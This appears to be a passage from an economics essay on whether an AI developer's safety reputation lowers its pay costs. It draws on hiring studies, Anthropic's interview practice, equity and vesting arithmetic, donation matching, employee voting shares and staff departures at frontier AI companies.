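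Momentum explains the earlier years less well. SignalFire's two-year window began in 2023, when OpenAI had ChatGPT and was the clear leader, yet Anthropic kept more of the people it hired. Data from late 2026 may show whether Anthropic keeps its staff when its momentum slows. Mowshowitz thought the company had a rough patch in the third quarter, when its models did less well against OpenAI's and its revenue grew by "only" 45 per cent in three months. If departures rose at the same time, momentum probably explains much of Anthropic's earlier retention. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic stops at the end of 2025, so it can't show whether they did.

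Colleagues matter too, because researchers often move in groups. When John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on the protein model AlphaFold, soon followed. Anthropic also hired the three founders of the London start-up HumanLoop and most of its engineers and researchers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 people from OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab before announcing it.

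Safety can still be part of the explanation when researchers join a developer to work with particular colleagues. Suppose one eminent researcher joins a careful developer because of its safety record, and four people follow because they want to work with her. The developer's reputation has then brought in five researchers, although four of them may not care about safety. The developer would not have to pay those four extra to join as long as she stayed, but if she left, it might lose them too.

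SignalFire reported that Anthropic's employees also praised the freedom it gave researchers, its intellectual culture, its flexible working and its clear career paths. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of shares that gives employees other than the founders votes on limited matters but no financial rights. These shares cost the company almost nothing in cash, and researchers who want a say in how it develops AI may value them.

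The destinations of DeepMind's leavers are a final reason for caution. In the year to August 2026, 25 per cent of them went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some surely chose Anthropic for its caution, but if safety were the leavers' main concern, Meta would not have come so close to Anthropic. Meta has no comparable reputation for safety, and it was offering the most money.

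### People who moved because of safety

Researchers can believe in their company's mission without being concerned about safety. Ajay Agrawal told MacLellan that the researchers who cited their company's mission thought they were living through a unique moment and that their work "could shape the future of civilization". Someone could believe that at any frontier developer, and might believe it most strongly at the least cautious one. Better evidence comes from people who said they moved because of safety.

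Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned and joined Anthropic. He said that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, so even in his case it is hard to tell whether the draw was a safer employer or a better-equipped one. For a safety researcher these may be the same thing, because a company that cares about her work will give her the computing power to do it.

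Concern for safety can evidently attract people to a company without keeping them there. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He left about six months later and joined Thinking Machines. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. He has since resigned.

These are a few prominent people, and most employees leave without explaining themselves in public. Those who do explain may prefer to cite safety rather than pay. But Leike's case is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because he gave up a senior post at the industry's leading company and criticised it as he left. His departure makes it hard to deny the argument's first premise, that some researchers will give something up for safety. It is very little evidence of what the typical engineer among Anthropic's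 5,300 staff would do.

Safe Superintelligence fits the argument least well. Sutskever founded it solely to build safe superintelligent AI, so it should have appealed to safety-minded people as much as any company did, but in 2025 it lost its chief executive to Meta. This was one person, and an executive may have different motives from a researcher. OpenAI's reported counteroffers also suggest that the start-up was attractive enough to make a much larger rival pay more, though the attraction may have been Sutskever's scientific reputation.

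If a careful developer makes its rivals pay more to keep their researchers, it gains an advantage over them even if its own pay is unchanged. That advantage would not appear in its accounts, and it would be hard to measure because the rivals' higher pay would look like ordinary competition for talent.

In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder of Thinking Machines to leave within a year. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve future ones. Her departure is a weak test of the safety argument, because Thinking Machines had not built its name mainly on safety. It is more useful for testing the rival explanations that researchers stay for their equity or their colleagues. Co-founders usually hold large stakes in their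 company and have chosen their colleagues, but four of them still left Thinking Machines.

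## Modest pay as a filter for motivated researchers

If Anthropic does pay less than OpenAI, the lower pay may also help it select researchers who share its mission, besides saving it money. An employer can't easily tell which applicants share its mission and which only say they do, but people who don't care about the mission have little reason to apply if they could earn more elsewhere.

The economists Handy and Katz made this argument about nonprofits in 1998. In their model, an employer can test applicants' ability but not their motivation, and committing to low pay ensures that only motivated people apply. The employer still needs the ability test, because low pay also attracts people who can't get a better job.

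### How low the pay should be

In *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, Delfgaauw and Dur (2005) worked out what an employer loses by using modest pay to select motivated workers. In their model, one employer has one vacancy, and workers differ only in how much they would enjoy working there. Those who would enjoy it more work harder and accept lower pay. Each worker has only some chance of seeing the advertisement, and applying takes time and effort.

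The employer has to announce its pay in advance. If it waited until after the interview, it would offer each candidate the least she would accept. Candidates would expect this, and nobody would go to the trouble of applying. Higher pay makes the employer more likely to fill the post, but also attracts less motivated applicants. If it can't tell which applicants are more motivated, it has to choose at random, so it does best to post a lower wage than it would if it could tell.

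For example, suppose two researchers care about safety and would take a developer's post for $700,000, while eight don't care and want $1 million. Each has a one in five chance of hearing about the post, and applying costs them nothing. A committed researcher's work is worth $1.6 million to the developer and an indifferent one's is worth $1.25 million. (These figures are invented.)

| Pay | Developer can see motives? | Chance of filling the post | Chance that the recruit is committed | Expected gain after pay |
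|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | Makes no difference | 36% | 100% | $324,000 |
| $1 million | No | 89% | 20% | $286,000 |
| $1 million | Yes | 89% | 40% | $349,000 |

A developer that can't tell committed researchers from indifferent ones does better by paying $700,000, even though the post then stays empty almost two-thirds of the time. A developer that can tell them apart does better by paying $1 million, because it can hire a committed researcher if one applies and an indifferent one otherwise. But if indifferent researchers did equally valuable work, paying $1 million would be far better whether or not the developer could tell them apart, with an expected gain of $536,000. In this example, the filter is worth using only because committed researchers do more valuable work as well as accepting lower pay.

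Delfgaauw and Dur assume that workers are equally able and that no other employer offers the same attraction. When ability varies, the filter has another drawback. Someone who would give up $300,000 a year to work for a safe employer will take a $700,000 job there if her best alternative pays $1 million, but not if it pays $2 million. Low pay therefore drives away very able people unless they care a great deal about safety.

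### Three experiments on who applies

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 agents to find out what public services some of the country's poorest municipalities lacked. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) studied the effect of offering 5,000 pesos a month at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The advertisements left out the salary, which people learned when they registered. Applicants then took a three-hour exam that included an intelligence test and a standard questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

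The higher salary attracted people who had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored higher on motivation, the opposite of what the screening argument predicts. At the lower salary, 43 per cent of the people selected for a job took it, compared with 58 per cent at the higher one. The higher salary also drew 26 per cent more applicants per site, although this increase was not statistically significant. Together, these two estimates imply that the government could hire about two-fifths fewer people at the lower salary.

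The motivation scores are the weakest part of this evidence, because people who want a government job have a reason to exaggerate their public spirit, especially if the job pays well. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of exaggeration and found little. But applicants for the higher-paying jobs were less likely to do charity work, even though they scored higher on the questionnaire. It seems safer to conclude that higher pay did little harm to motivation than that it improved it.

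Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. Zambia was recruiting health workers for remote villages in 2010. The recruitment posters had the line "boost your career" in half of 48 districts, chosen at random, and "Want to serve your community?" in the rest. The job was the same everywhere. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same promotion prospects, so any later difference in their work should have come from who had applied.

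The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, averaging 2.34 against 2.51, although the difference was not statistically significant. Local panels then chose mainly on skill, and the people they picked averaged 2.55 for devotion in both groups. Over 18 months, the recruits from the career districts visited 29 per cent more households. They were no more likely to leave, and the share of underweight young children in the areas they served fell by a quarter.

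Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that able people had good alternatives, so they would apply for a village health job only if they cared about the village. The most able applicants were therefore also among the most committed, and panels that chose on ability got commitment as well. If the panels had chosen at random, recruits in the career districts would typically have been slightly less committed, at 2.46 against 2.54. These differences are small and imprecise, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that the career recruits did more.

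The Ugandan results support the screening argument. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited village women as part-time health promoters. Promoters give health advice and sell goods such as soap and painkillers for a small profit. Their earnings vary widely, so leaflets for the same job could list very different figures. Some listed monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings (about $59), some up to 30,000, and some at least 7,000 (about $2).

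J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised earnings attracted about three applicants per post and the lowest about two. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. Among women who only read the leaflets and answered questions, 47 per cent of those shown the highest figure thought the job put making money ahead of social goals, against 40 per cent of the comparison group.

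Recruits who had seen the lowest figure carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Those who had seen the highest were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Disappointment may explain much of the quitting, since someone promised up to 200,000 shillings could easily earn far less. Ashraf and colleagues, citing the same study, link a gap of that size to recruits earning less than they expected. The effect on who applied is better evidence that modest pay filters for motivated people.

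### Why the results differ

The leaflets in Uganda described a job that was partly charity and partly sales, and readers used the pay to help judge which part mattered more. The highest pay figure was also nearly 29 times the lowest. In Mexico, the advertisement described the job before people heard the salary, and paying a third more doesn't make a government post helping poor communities look like a business.

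The Ugandan women also had less to give up. Promoters worked about 15 hours a week, usually alongside another occupation, so an able woman could take the job without turning down a better one. There was therefore less reason than in Zambia to expect the abler applicants to be more committed. BRAC also had only two or three applicants for each post, while the Zambian panels had nearly five to interview and could choose the best.

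Dal Bó and colleagues offer another reason. In their model, higher pay lowers applicants' average motivation if motivation is unrelated to what people could earn elsewhere, but raises it if people who could earn more elsewhere also tend to be more motivated. They think the second case fits Mexico. Low pay is therefore most useful to an employer that has few applicants and whose purpose outsiders could easily misunderstand.

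### What low pay would filter at an AI developer

Frontier developers are more like the Zambian health service than BRAC, because they can be selective and ability matters greatly to them. Ashraf told the American Economic Association that a small difference in talent can make a huge difference to results. That is probably even truer of people who design AI models, so a careful developer has good reason not to pay badly.

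But when the Zambian panels chose able applicants, they got committed ones only because able people had given something up to apply. Only some of an AI developer's recruits give something up. A researcher who could earn $10 million at Meta and works at Anthropic for $1 million must want something besides salary, though that may be shares she expects to rise. An engineer who earns $400,000 at an ordinary software company gets a large raise by joining Anthropic, so accepting the job isn't evidence about her motives. Anthropic's pay probably filters for motivation among its star researchers but hardly anyone else.

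To filter out that engineer too, Anthropic would have to offer her less than $400,000. Because it pays everyone at the same level equally, it would also have to offer less to other engineers at her level. It would then lose those with offers from OpenAI or Google, unless they valued safety at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A company that wants to grow quickly can't easily leave jobs unfilled while it waits for such people. Fore counted more than 500 open roles at Anthropic in August 2026, including over 60 in AI research and engineering.

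This helps explain why Amodei, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios that month, was worried about newcomers' motives. People who joined in 2021 took a chance on an unproven start-up, while most people who join now can expect to become richer. Many people mocked the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* repeats the engineer Gergely Orosz's point that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI developer and so has little cause to complain. The accounts of the British subsidiaries suggest that OpenAI pays more, but the objection is fair even if Anthropic comes second, because a company that pays near the top of the market can't expect its pay to put off people who want money.

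Paying well may still be the right choice, because the Mexican and Zambian results suggest that better offers attract more capable people without much loss of motivation. But a developer that pays well needs another way to judge applicants' motives.

### Anthropic's interview question

Anthropic tries to do this in a culture interview that every candidate has to take. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that one applicant recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up developing AI on safety grounds and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company gives interviewers suggested questions but not a full script. Two former employees said the question about shares was not always part of the interview, but posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind indicate that candidates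 were hearing it in 2025, well before the reports of Amodei's concern.

Because Anthropic doesn't negotiate over pay, candidates can be honest about how motivated they are without weakening their bargaining position. Delfgaauw and Dur show that if an employer commits to a wage, motivated applicants who can prove their motivation will do so, because it improves their chances of being hired without lowering their pay.

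A fixed wage does not stop indifferent candidates from lying, though. Delfgaauw and Dur point out that if applicants can't prove their motivation, all of them will claim to be as motivated as possible, and the employer will learn nothing. Anyone can now read Anthropic's question in the news and guess the right answer. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, which the founder of one coaching company defended by saying it could raise a salary by $200,000. Candidates who prepare that thoroughly can also prepare an answer about the shares.

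Honest answers to the question may even count against candidates. One candidate wrote on Blind that they admitted they wouldn't be happy if the shares went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. But a person can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still think the company was right to give it up. If interviewers want to hear that a candidate wouldn't mind, they will tend to reject candid people and pass people who pretend convincingly.

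The question is probably still worth asking, because it also tells candidates about the company. An applicant who learns that Anthropic might sacrifice its share price for safety may decide to work somewhere else, even if she answered perfectly. The Ugandan leaflets filtered applicants in the same way, by changing what people thought the job was. The question can only filter out candidates who believe the company might really make that sacrifice.

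Answers about what candidates have already done are harder to fake. The culture interview also asks about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. A coached candidate could invent a story, but a work history is harder to invent. A researcher who has spent five years at a public safety institute for less than half of what a developer would have paid her has already shown that she will give up money. A new graduate has had little chance to show this. Delfgaauw and Dur suggest that motives may be easier to judge in older workers because their employment history can reveal them.

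Even thorough checks would probably replace only part of what a pay filter does. Ashraf and colleagues found that the applicant traits that best predicted performance explained 44 per cent of the extra visits made by the career recruits. The rest came from qualities they had not measured, and they concluded that an employer can't reproduce the effect of self-selection by choosing on traits it can observe. Selection is harder still for interviewers at Anthropic because candidates know which traits the company is looking for.

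## How equity pay changes the bargain

Shares make up nearly two-thirds of what Anthropic spends on its average employee, so a candidate who tells its interviewers that she could live with worthless shares is saying she could live with losing most of her pay. Shares also make it hard to tell whether she is giving anything up for safety, because the value of her package depends on how much she expects them to be worth.

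### How much growth makes up for a lower offer

Suppose a rival offers a researcher $2 million a year in cash. A safety-minded developer offers $450,000 in cash and shares worth $850,000 on the day of the grant, a package close to Anthropic's average. The second offer totals $1.3 million, so she seems to accept a 35 per cent discount by taking it. But if she expects the shares to be worth 1.82 times as much by the time she can sell them, the two offers are worth the same to her.

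More generally, let L be the rival's offer in cash, c the developer's cash and s the value of its shares at the grant. The offers are equal if the shares grow by a factor of

g* = (L − c)/s,

which here is (2.0 − 0.45)/0.85 = 1.82. If she expects the shares to grow by a factor of only 1.5, the package is worth $1.725 million to her and her real discount is 14 per cent. If she expects them to triple, she thinks she is getting $3 million, half as much again as the rival offered. When the rival also pays partly in shares, L is its cash plus whatever she expects its shares to become, so a choice between Anthropic and OpenAI depends on her forecasts for both.

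A researcher who cares about safety needs less growth in the shares to accept the careful developer's offer. If working there is worth v to her, she accepts whenever c + sg + v is at least L. She might accept because she values safety at $700,000 a year and expects no growth, or because she cares nothing about safety and expects growth of 82 per cent. Someone who knows only the two offers and her decision can't tell which.

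Vesting makes an equity offer look better to people who plan to stay. Companies often grant several years' shares at once and hand them over in instalments. Suppose the developer grants four years' worth, $3.4 million, when she joins, and she receives a quarter at the end of each year. The later instalments have longer to grow, so growth of about 25.5 per cent a year is enough to match the rival over the four years. If she expects to leave after two years, the shares must grow by 47 per cent a year, and if she expects to leave after one, they must grow by the full 82 per cent.

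Risk makes the developer's shares less attractive to a researcher. Suppose the shares are equally likely to halve or to rise, and that she values money logarithmically, so that an extra dollar matters half as much to her once she has twice as much. If she has no savings, the shares have to rise to 4.8 times their starting value in the good case to be as attractive as $2 million in cash, which means they must average 2.7 times their starting value across the two cases. With $5 million in savings she can bear the risk more easily, and an average of 1.95 times is enough. So a young researcher with little money who accepts this offer is either very optimistic about the shares or cares about something else in the job.

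### The sacrifice at signing and the windfall afterwards

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The table applies the example to people who joined at different times. The gains shown are somewhat too large because they don't account for new shares the company issued after they joined. The table also counts the first year's shares as if the recruit could already sell them.

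| Joined | Company's value at the time | $850,000 of shares at the offer price | With $450,000 in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | $61.5 billion | $20.7 million | $21.2 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $7.0 million | $7.4 million |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $1.3 million | $1.8 million |

Someone who joined at the June valuation (Fortune, 2026) and turned down $2 million was still 11 per cent worse off at the offer price. After eleven days of trading, the shares closed at about $105 on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026). That would put her 6 per cent ahead, though her reasons for joining had not changed.

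Whether a researcher made a sacrifice depends on what she expected her shares to be worth when she signed. A recruit in the summer of 2025 might have thought the shares had a one in ten chance of growing 24-fold and a nine in ten chance of ending up worthless. That is average growth of 2.4 times, so she gave up nothing unless the risk bothered her. A colleague who expected the shares to stay flat gave up 35 per cent of her pay and then got extremely lucky. They now have the same fortune, and neither that fortune nor their modest salaries can show who made a sacrifice.

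Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff. The typical employee has much less. The seven founders held about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion in all. If the $232 billion includes their holdings, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. An estimated 598 other employees are worth more than $100 million each. If their wealth is in Anthropic shares, they hold at least $60 billion, and the remaining 4,700 or so employees would average at most $7 million.

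Many of them are also new. EconoTimes reports Paul Kedrosky's view that recent recruits hold stock at much higher prices than earlier ones. A company that relied on rising shares to make up for lower pay will find this harder with every recruit, because a company worth $1.5 trillion would have to reach $36 trillion to grow 24-fold again.

### Why companies pay in shares

The usual explanation for equity pay, that shareholders work harder, makes little sense in a large company. An Anthropic employee with $44 million in shares owns about 0.003 per cent of the company. If her extra effort made the company worth $10 million more, her shares would gain about $290.

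In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005), Oyer and Schaefer calculated how large middle managers' grants of stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) should be if companies used them to motivate people, to attract optimists, or to keep staff from leaving. They rejected motivation as the reason. The actual grants were consistent with the other two, so a company that pays in shares seems to select people who believe in its prospects and then retain them.

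Believing in a company's prospects is different from believing in its mission, but the two probably go together at Anthropic. Someone who thinks customers and governments will come to prefer a careful developer has reason both to admire the company and to expect its shares to rise. If she thinks the shares are worth 1.5 times their price, the developer can replace $150,000 of her cash pay with $100,000 of shares and save $50,000. A careless company with equally enthusiastic staff could do the same, so the saving offsets the cost of safety only if the company's caution made her optimistic.

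*Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (Bergman and Jenter, 2007) examines the limit to how much a company can gain from its employees' optimism about its shares. Bergman and Jenter noted that employees often buy their own company's shares at full price for their retirement accounts, especially after the price has gone up. Since these employees already depend on the company for their wages, this suggests that many of them overrate its shares. But an optimist who can buy shares on the stock market has no need to accept lower pay to get them. In their model, paying optimists in options makes sense for a company only if staff prefer those options to the shares on the market, or if the market overvalues the shares. They also found that companies tended to give options widely when their staff were optimistic.

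The listing should therefore have changed the bargain at Anthropic. While the company was private, working there was one of the few ways to own its shares. Now the researcher in the example can take the rival's $2 million, buy $850,000 of Anthropic shares and keep $1.15 million in cash. At Anthropic she would have the same shares but only $450,000 in cash. She would be $700,000 worse off there however fast the shares grow, so their growth no longer makes up for the 35 per cent discount.

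A recruit still can't easily copy a large initial grant by buying shares herself. To match a four-year grant, she would have to buy $3.4 million of shares on her first day, before she had earned anything. If the shares collapse, a recruit with a grant can also resign and start again elsewhere, having lost much less than someone who had bought them. But growth in the shares now explains much less of a recruit's willingness to accept lower pay than it did a year ago. The people Anthropic hires in 2027 should therefore be better evidence of what its reputation for safety is worth than those it hired in 2025.

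### Shares and speed

Shares also give employees a reason to want their company to move fast. A decision that took 1 per cent off Anthropic's share price would cost someone with the average stake about $440,000, roughly as much as the company spends on her cash pay and benefits in a year. A researcher who would give up $100,000 a year to work for a careful developer might still object to a delay that cost her four times that at once.

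The share price can move by far more than 1 per cent. EconoTimes reported that the shares reached $115.10 on the first day, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they fell close to $83 on the second before closing at $88.91. Over those two days, the average stake rose from $44 million to about $61 million, then lost most of that gain.

A careless developer's shares could also become worthless after a disaster, so shareholders have some interest in safety. But they would bear only a small part of the harm from a very serious accident, while getting their full share of the profits from moving faster. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would not let business or political pressure set its pace. Eleven days later it announced the six-week delay to its next model. The shares closed that day well above their price of 20 November, so investors evidently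 did not panic, though one closing price can't separate the effect of the delay from everything else on investors' minds.

Outside investors have little formal power to make Anthropic move faster, because the founders control 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Employees can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave. This tactic worked at OpenAI after the board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

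Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and his removal put the deal in doubt. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days after his dismissal, following the staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

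It is hard to know how much the money mattered. Many employees admired Altman, the board gave them almost no explanation, and refusing to sign a letter that nearly everyone else has signed is uncomfortable. Threatening to leave also carried little financial risk, since Microsoft had said it would match their pay. It is also not clear that staff were choosing money over safety, because an independent review later found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety.

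OpenAI's board had the legal power to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and many of the staff had joined because of that mission. But when the board made a decision that threatened the company's value, almost all the staff sided against it. A developer that attracts people who care about safety and pays them in shares might find a few years later that they resist the decisions they once wanted it to be able to make.

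### The price of criticism

Six months after the letter, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested, which most people would consider theirs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost his family about 85 per cent of its net worth. After the story came out, Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from their promises.

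Kokotajlo was willing to give up a larger share of his wealth than people gave up in any of the studies of socially responsible employers, and he did it for the right to speak rather than for a better employer. This is strong evidence that some researchers will give up a lot of money for their principles. But he was one of very few known to have refused to sign, and the number who signed and kept quiet may be better evidence of how the typical researcher behaves.

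The agreements also make it harder for recruits to tell whether a company is as careful as its reputation suggests. Recruits learn how careful a company is partly from its former employees. If a careless developer can use shares to silence them, it can keep a better reputation than it deserves.

Even without a contract, owning shares gives employees some reason not to speak out against the company. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose $44,000 if her public warning lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. That incentive ends once she sells, so criticism of Anthropic might increase as employees sell their shares over the next year. Some people speak out regardless. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, addressed a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

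### Giving the shares away

When employees donate shares to charity, Anthropic matches the gift with shares of its own, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The match partly offsets the advantage of taking a careless developer's higher salary and donating the difference.

Suppose the match is one for one with no limit, and that the researcher cares as much about a dollar given to her favourite cause as a dollar she keeps. If she gives away all $850,000 of her shares, her cause gets $1.7 million, and she still has $450,000 in cash. That comes to $2.15 million, more than the rival's $2 million, even if the shares never grow. If she gives away only a quarter of them, the growth she needs falls from 1.82 times to 1.46. In general, when she gives away a fraction f and the company adds m for each dollar she gives, the formula becomes

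g* = (L − c)/(s(1 + fm)).

Matching donations is an efficient way to pay committed researchers more, because only donors can collect the match. If a developer pays everyone at a level the same, giving 200 committed researchers out of 1,000 another $100,000 through an ordinary raise would cost $100 million, since all 1,000 would get it. Matching a $100,000 gift from each of those 200 would cost $20 million. The developer doesn't need to know who they are, and candidates gain nothing by claiming to be generous unless they give their shares away.

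The match is still a cost. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the other shareholders bear it, and that the company had to record a non-cash expense for it. If a researcher accepts $100,000 less in salary because of a match that costs $100,000 in shares, the developer has saved nothing. The programme is worthwhile only if donors value it at more than it costs, perhaps because they would rather give through Anthropic than earn the same sum elsewhere, or if it attracts people the company could not have hired otherwise.

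The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. This should make it easier for employees to believe that the company's leaders are not mainly after money, although each founder would still keep about $4 billion. Some scepticism is reasonable, as the historian Benjamin Soskis told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' majority comes from a single special share, so they would keep control of the company even after giving away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares.

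People who plan to give their money away still have a reason to care about the share price, and may care about it even more, because a donor can always find a use for more money. When a delay lowers the share price by 1 per cent, each founder's planned gifts shrink by about $159 million. Someone who sincerely wants to do good with that money can find this a very persuasive reason not to delay.

### Votes for employees

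Employees' special voting shares, called Class E, let them vote on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. How much influence this gives a researcher depends on how the founders and the company's trust divide power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, as Zinner explains, and the founders' special share decides the election of the other three. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

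Employees' power to help overrule the trust could protect the company's mission if the trust neglected it, but could also undermine that mission. The trust is supposed to be able to put safety ahead of profit because its members don't gain from a higher share price, while employees with shares could gain a great deal. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Anthropic's would have a formal vote, so a dispute might be more orderly, but there is no reason to assume that they would vote for caution when it was expensive.

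### Rich enough to stay, or to leave

Unvested shares give people a reason to stay at a company whatever they think of its mission. If the shares triple in her first year, the researcher with a four-year grant of $3.4 million has $7.65 million still to vest, and her pay for the next three years is $3 million a year including cash. A rival that could have hired her for about $1.3 million a year when she joined must now offer more than twice as much. If the shares halve instead, she earns only $875,000 a year, and an ordinary offer will tempt her away. Unvested shares probably explain some of the loyalty Anthropic's staff showed in 2025.

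Once shares have vested, they no longer tie a researcher to her employer, because she keeps them if she leaves. But they also make her rich, which changes how she responds to the next offer. A $2 million signing bonus would triple the wealth of someone with $1 million in savings, but add less than 5 per cent to that of someone with $44 million. If both judge the bonus relative to what they already have, the richer one needs only a mild preference for her present employer to turn it down.

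Wealth therefore makes every feature of a job other than pay more important, including safety. An employee who no longer needs the money has little reason to keep working on something she thinks is reckless, or to put up with dull work and long hours at a company she admires. She may retire, start her own company, or go to a public safety institute that pays a fraction of what she earned before. Her departure could still do some good for AI safety, but it would not reduce Anthropic's staff costs.

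This has barely been tested. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, worth about $4.4 million for the average holder at the offer price, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. AsiaOne reports that many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring of 2027. Until then, the value of those holdings still depends on the share price, which gives employees some reason to stay and protect it.

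The best-known recent departures are weak evidence about the effect of the listing. On 25 November, Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) relayed a rumour that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's coding product, was joining OpenAI, but he had left Anthropic in October. Coxon had left a month earlier. If many of Anthropic's employees are still there in late 2027, when they can sell much more of their stock and rivals are still bidding for them, it will be much harder to argue that they stayed only for the shares.

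## Whether the advantage survives doubt, imitation and growth

An employee who has sold her shares and still turns down OpenAI must want something else from Anthropic. If she wants a careful employer, she will stay only while she believes that Anthropic is careful and OpenAI is less so. Even if she never changes her mind, her preference won't lower Anthropic's wages once the company has grown so large that it also has to hire people who don't share that preference.

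### What makes a safety claim believable

Any developer can say it puts safety first. Researchers have more reason to believe the claim when the developer does something that a careless one would not.

Suppose a developer could make $200 million from a contract that many researchers object to, and that refusing it would improve its reputation enough to save $300 million in pay. Even a developer with no interest in safety would refuse, so researchers couldn't infer a developer's motives from the refusal. If the better reputation would save only $50 million, a developer with no interest in safety would take the contract, and one that still refused would be giving up $150 million for its principles.

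More generally, if an act costs C and saves V in pay, it shows that the company values its principles at C − V or more, but it shows nothing if V is larger than C. This is a problem for the strong version of the argument, in which cheaper researchers cover the whole cost of safety, because the acts that best persuade researchers are the ones that cost the company more than it saves in pay.

Some researchers may not care why a company refuses harmful contracts, as long as it refuses them. But if it refuses only to please recruits, they should expect it to stop refusing once recruits become easier to find.

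A company can also choose acts that would hurt a careless rival more than itself. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed, without waiting for its competitors, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and that it has since begun working with them. A company that tests its models thoroughly risks little by letting them in, but one with something to hide could lose a lot. An act like this can therefore persuade researchers and still pay for itself.

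### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to permit every lawful military use of its models is the best recent example of a costly act. Nolan reports that a district court found the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights, though an appeals panel later upheld the company's designation as a security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that some customers might demand extra contractual protections.

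The company may not have foreseen the designation when it refused, so the damage was probably greater than what it knowingly gave up. But once it knew the consequences, it went to court instead of giving way, which is more persuasive than the first refusal.

Hundreds of employees at two rivals, Google and OpenAI, urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. An early count in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. These were small minorities, since Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, although most of Google's staff have little to do with frontier AI.

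The letter is good evidence that some people at rival companies valued the refusal, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic could hire them for less. The signers were asking their own employers to adopt Anthropic's limits, and if that had worked they would have had less reason to move. A better test would be whether candidates accepted Anthropic's offers more often after February, or whether the signers later joined the company. The published ratio of Anthropic's arrivals to departures stops at the end of 2025, before the dispute.

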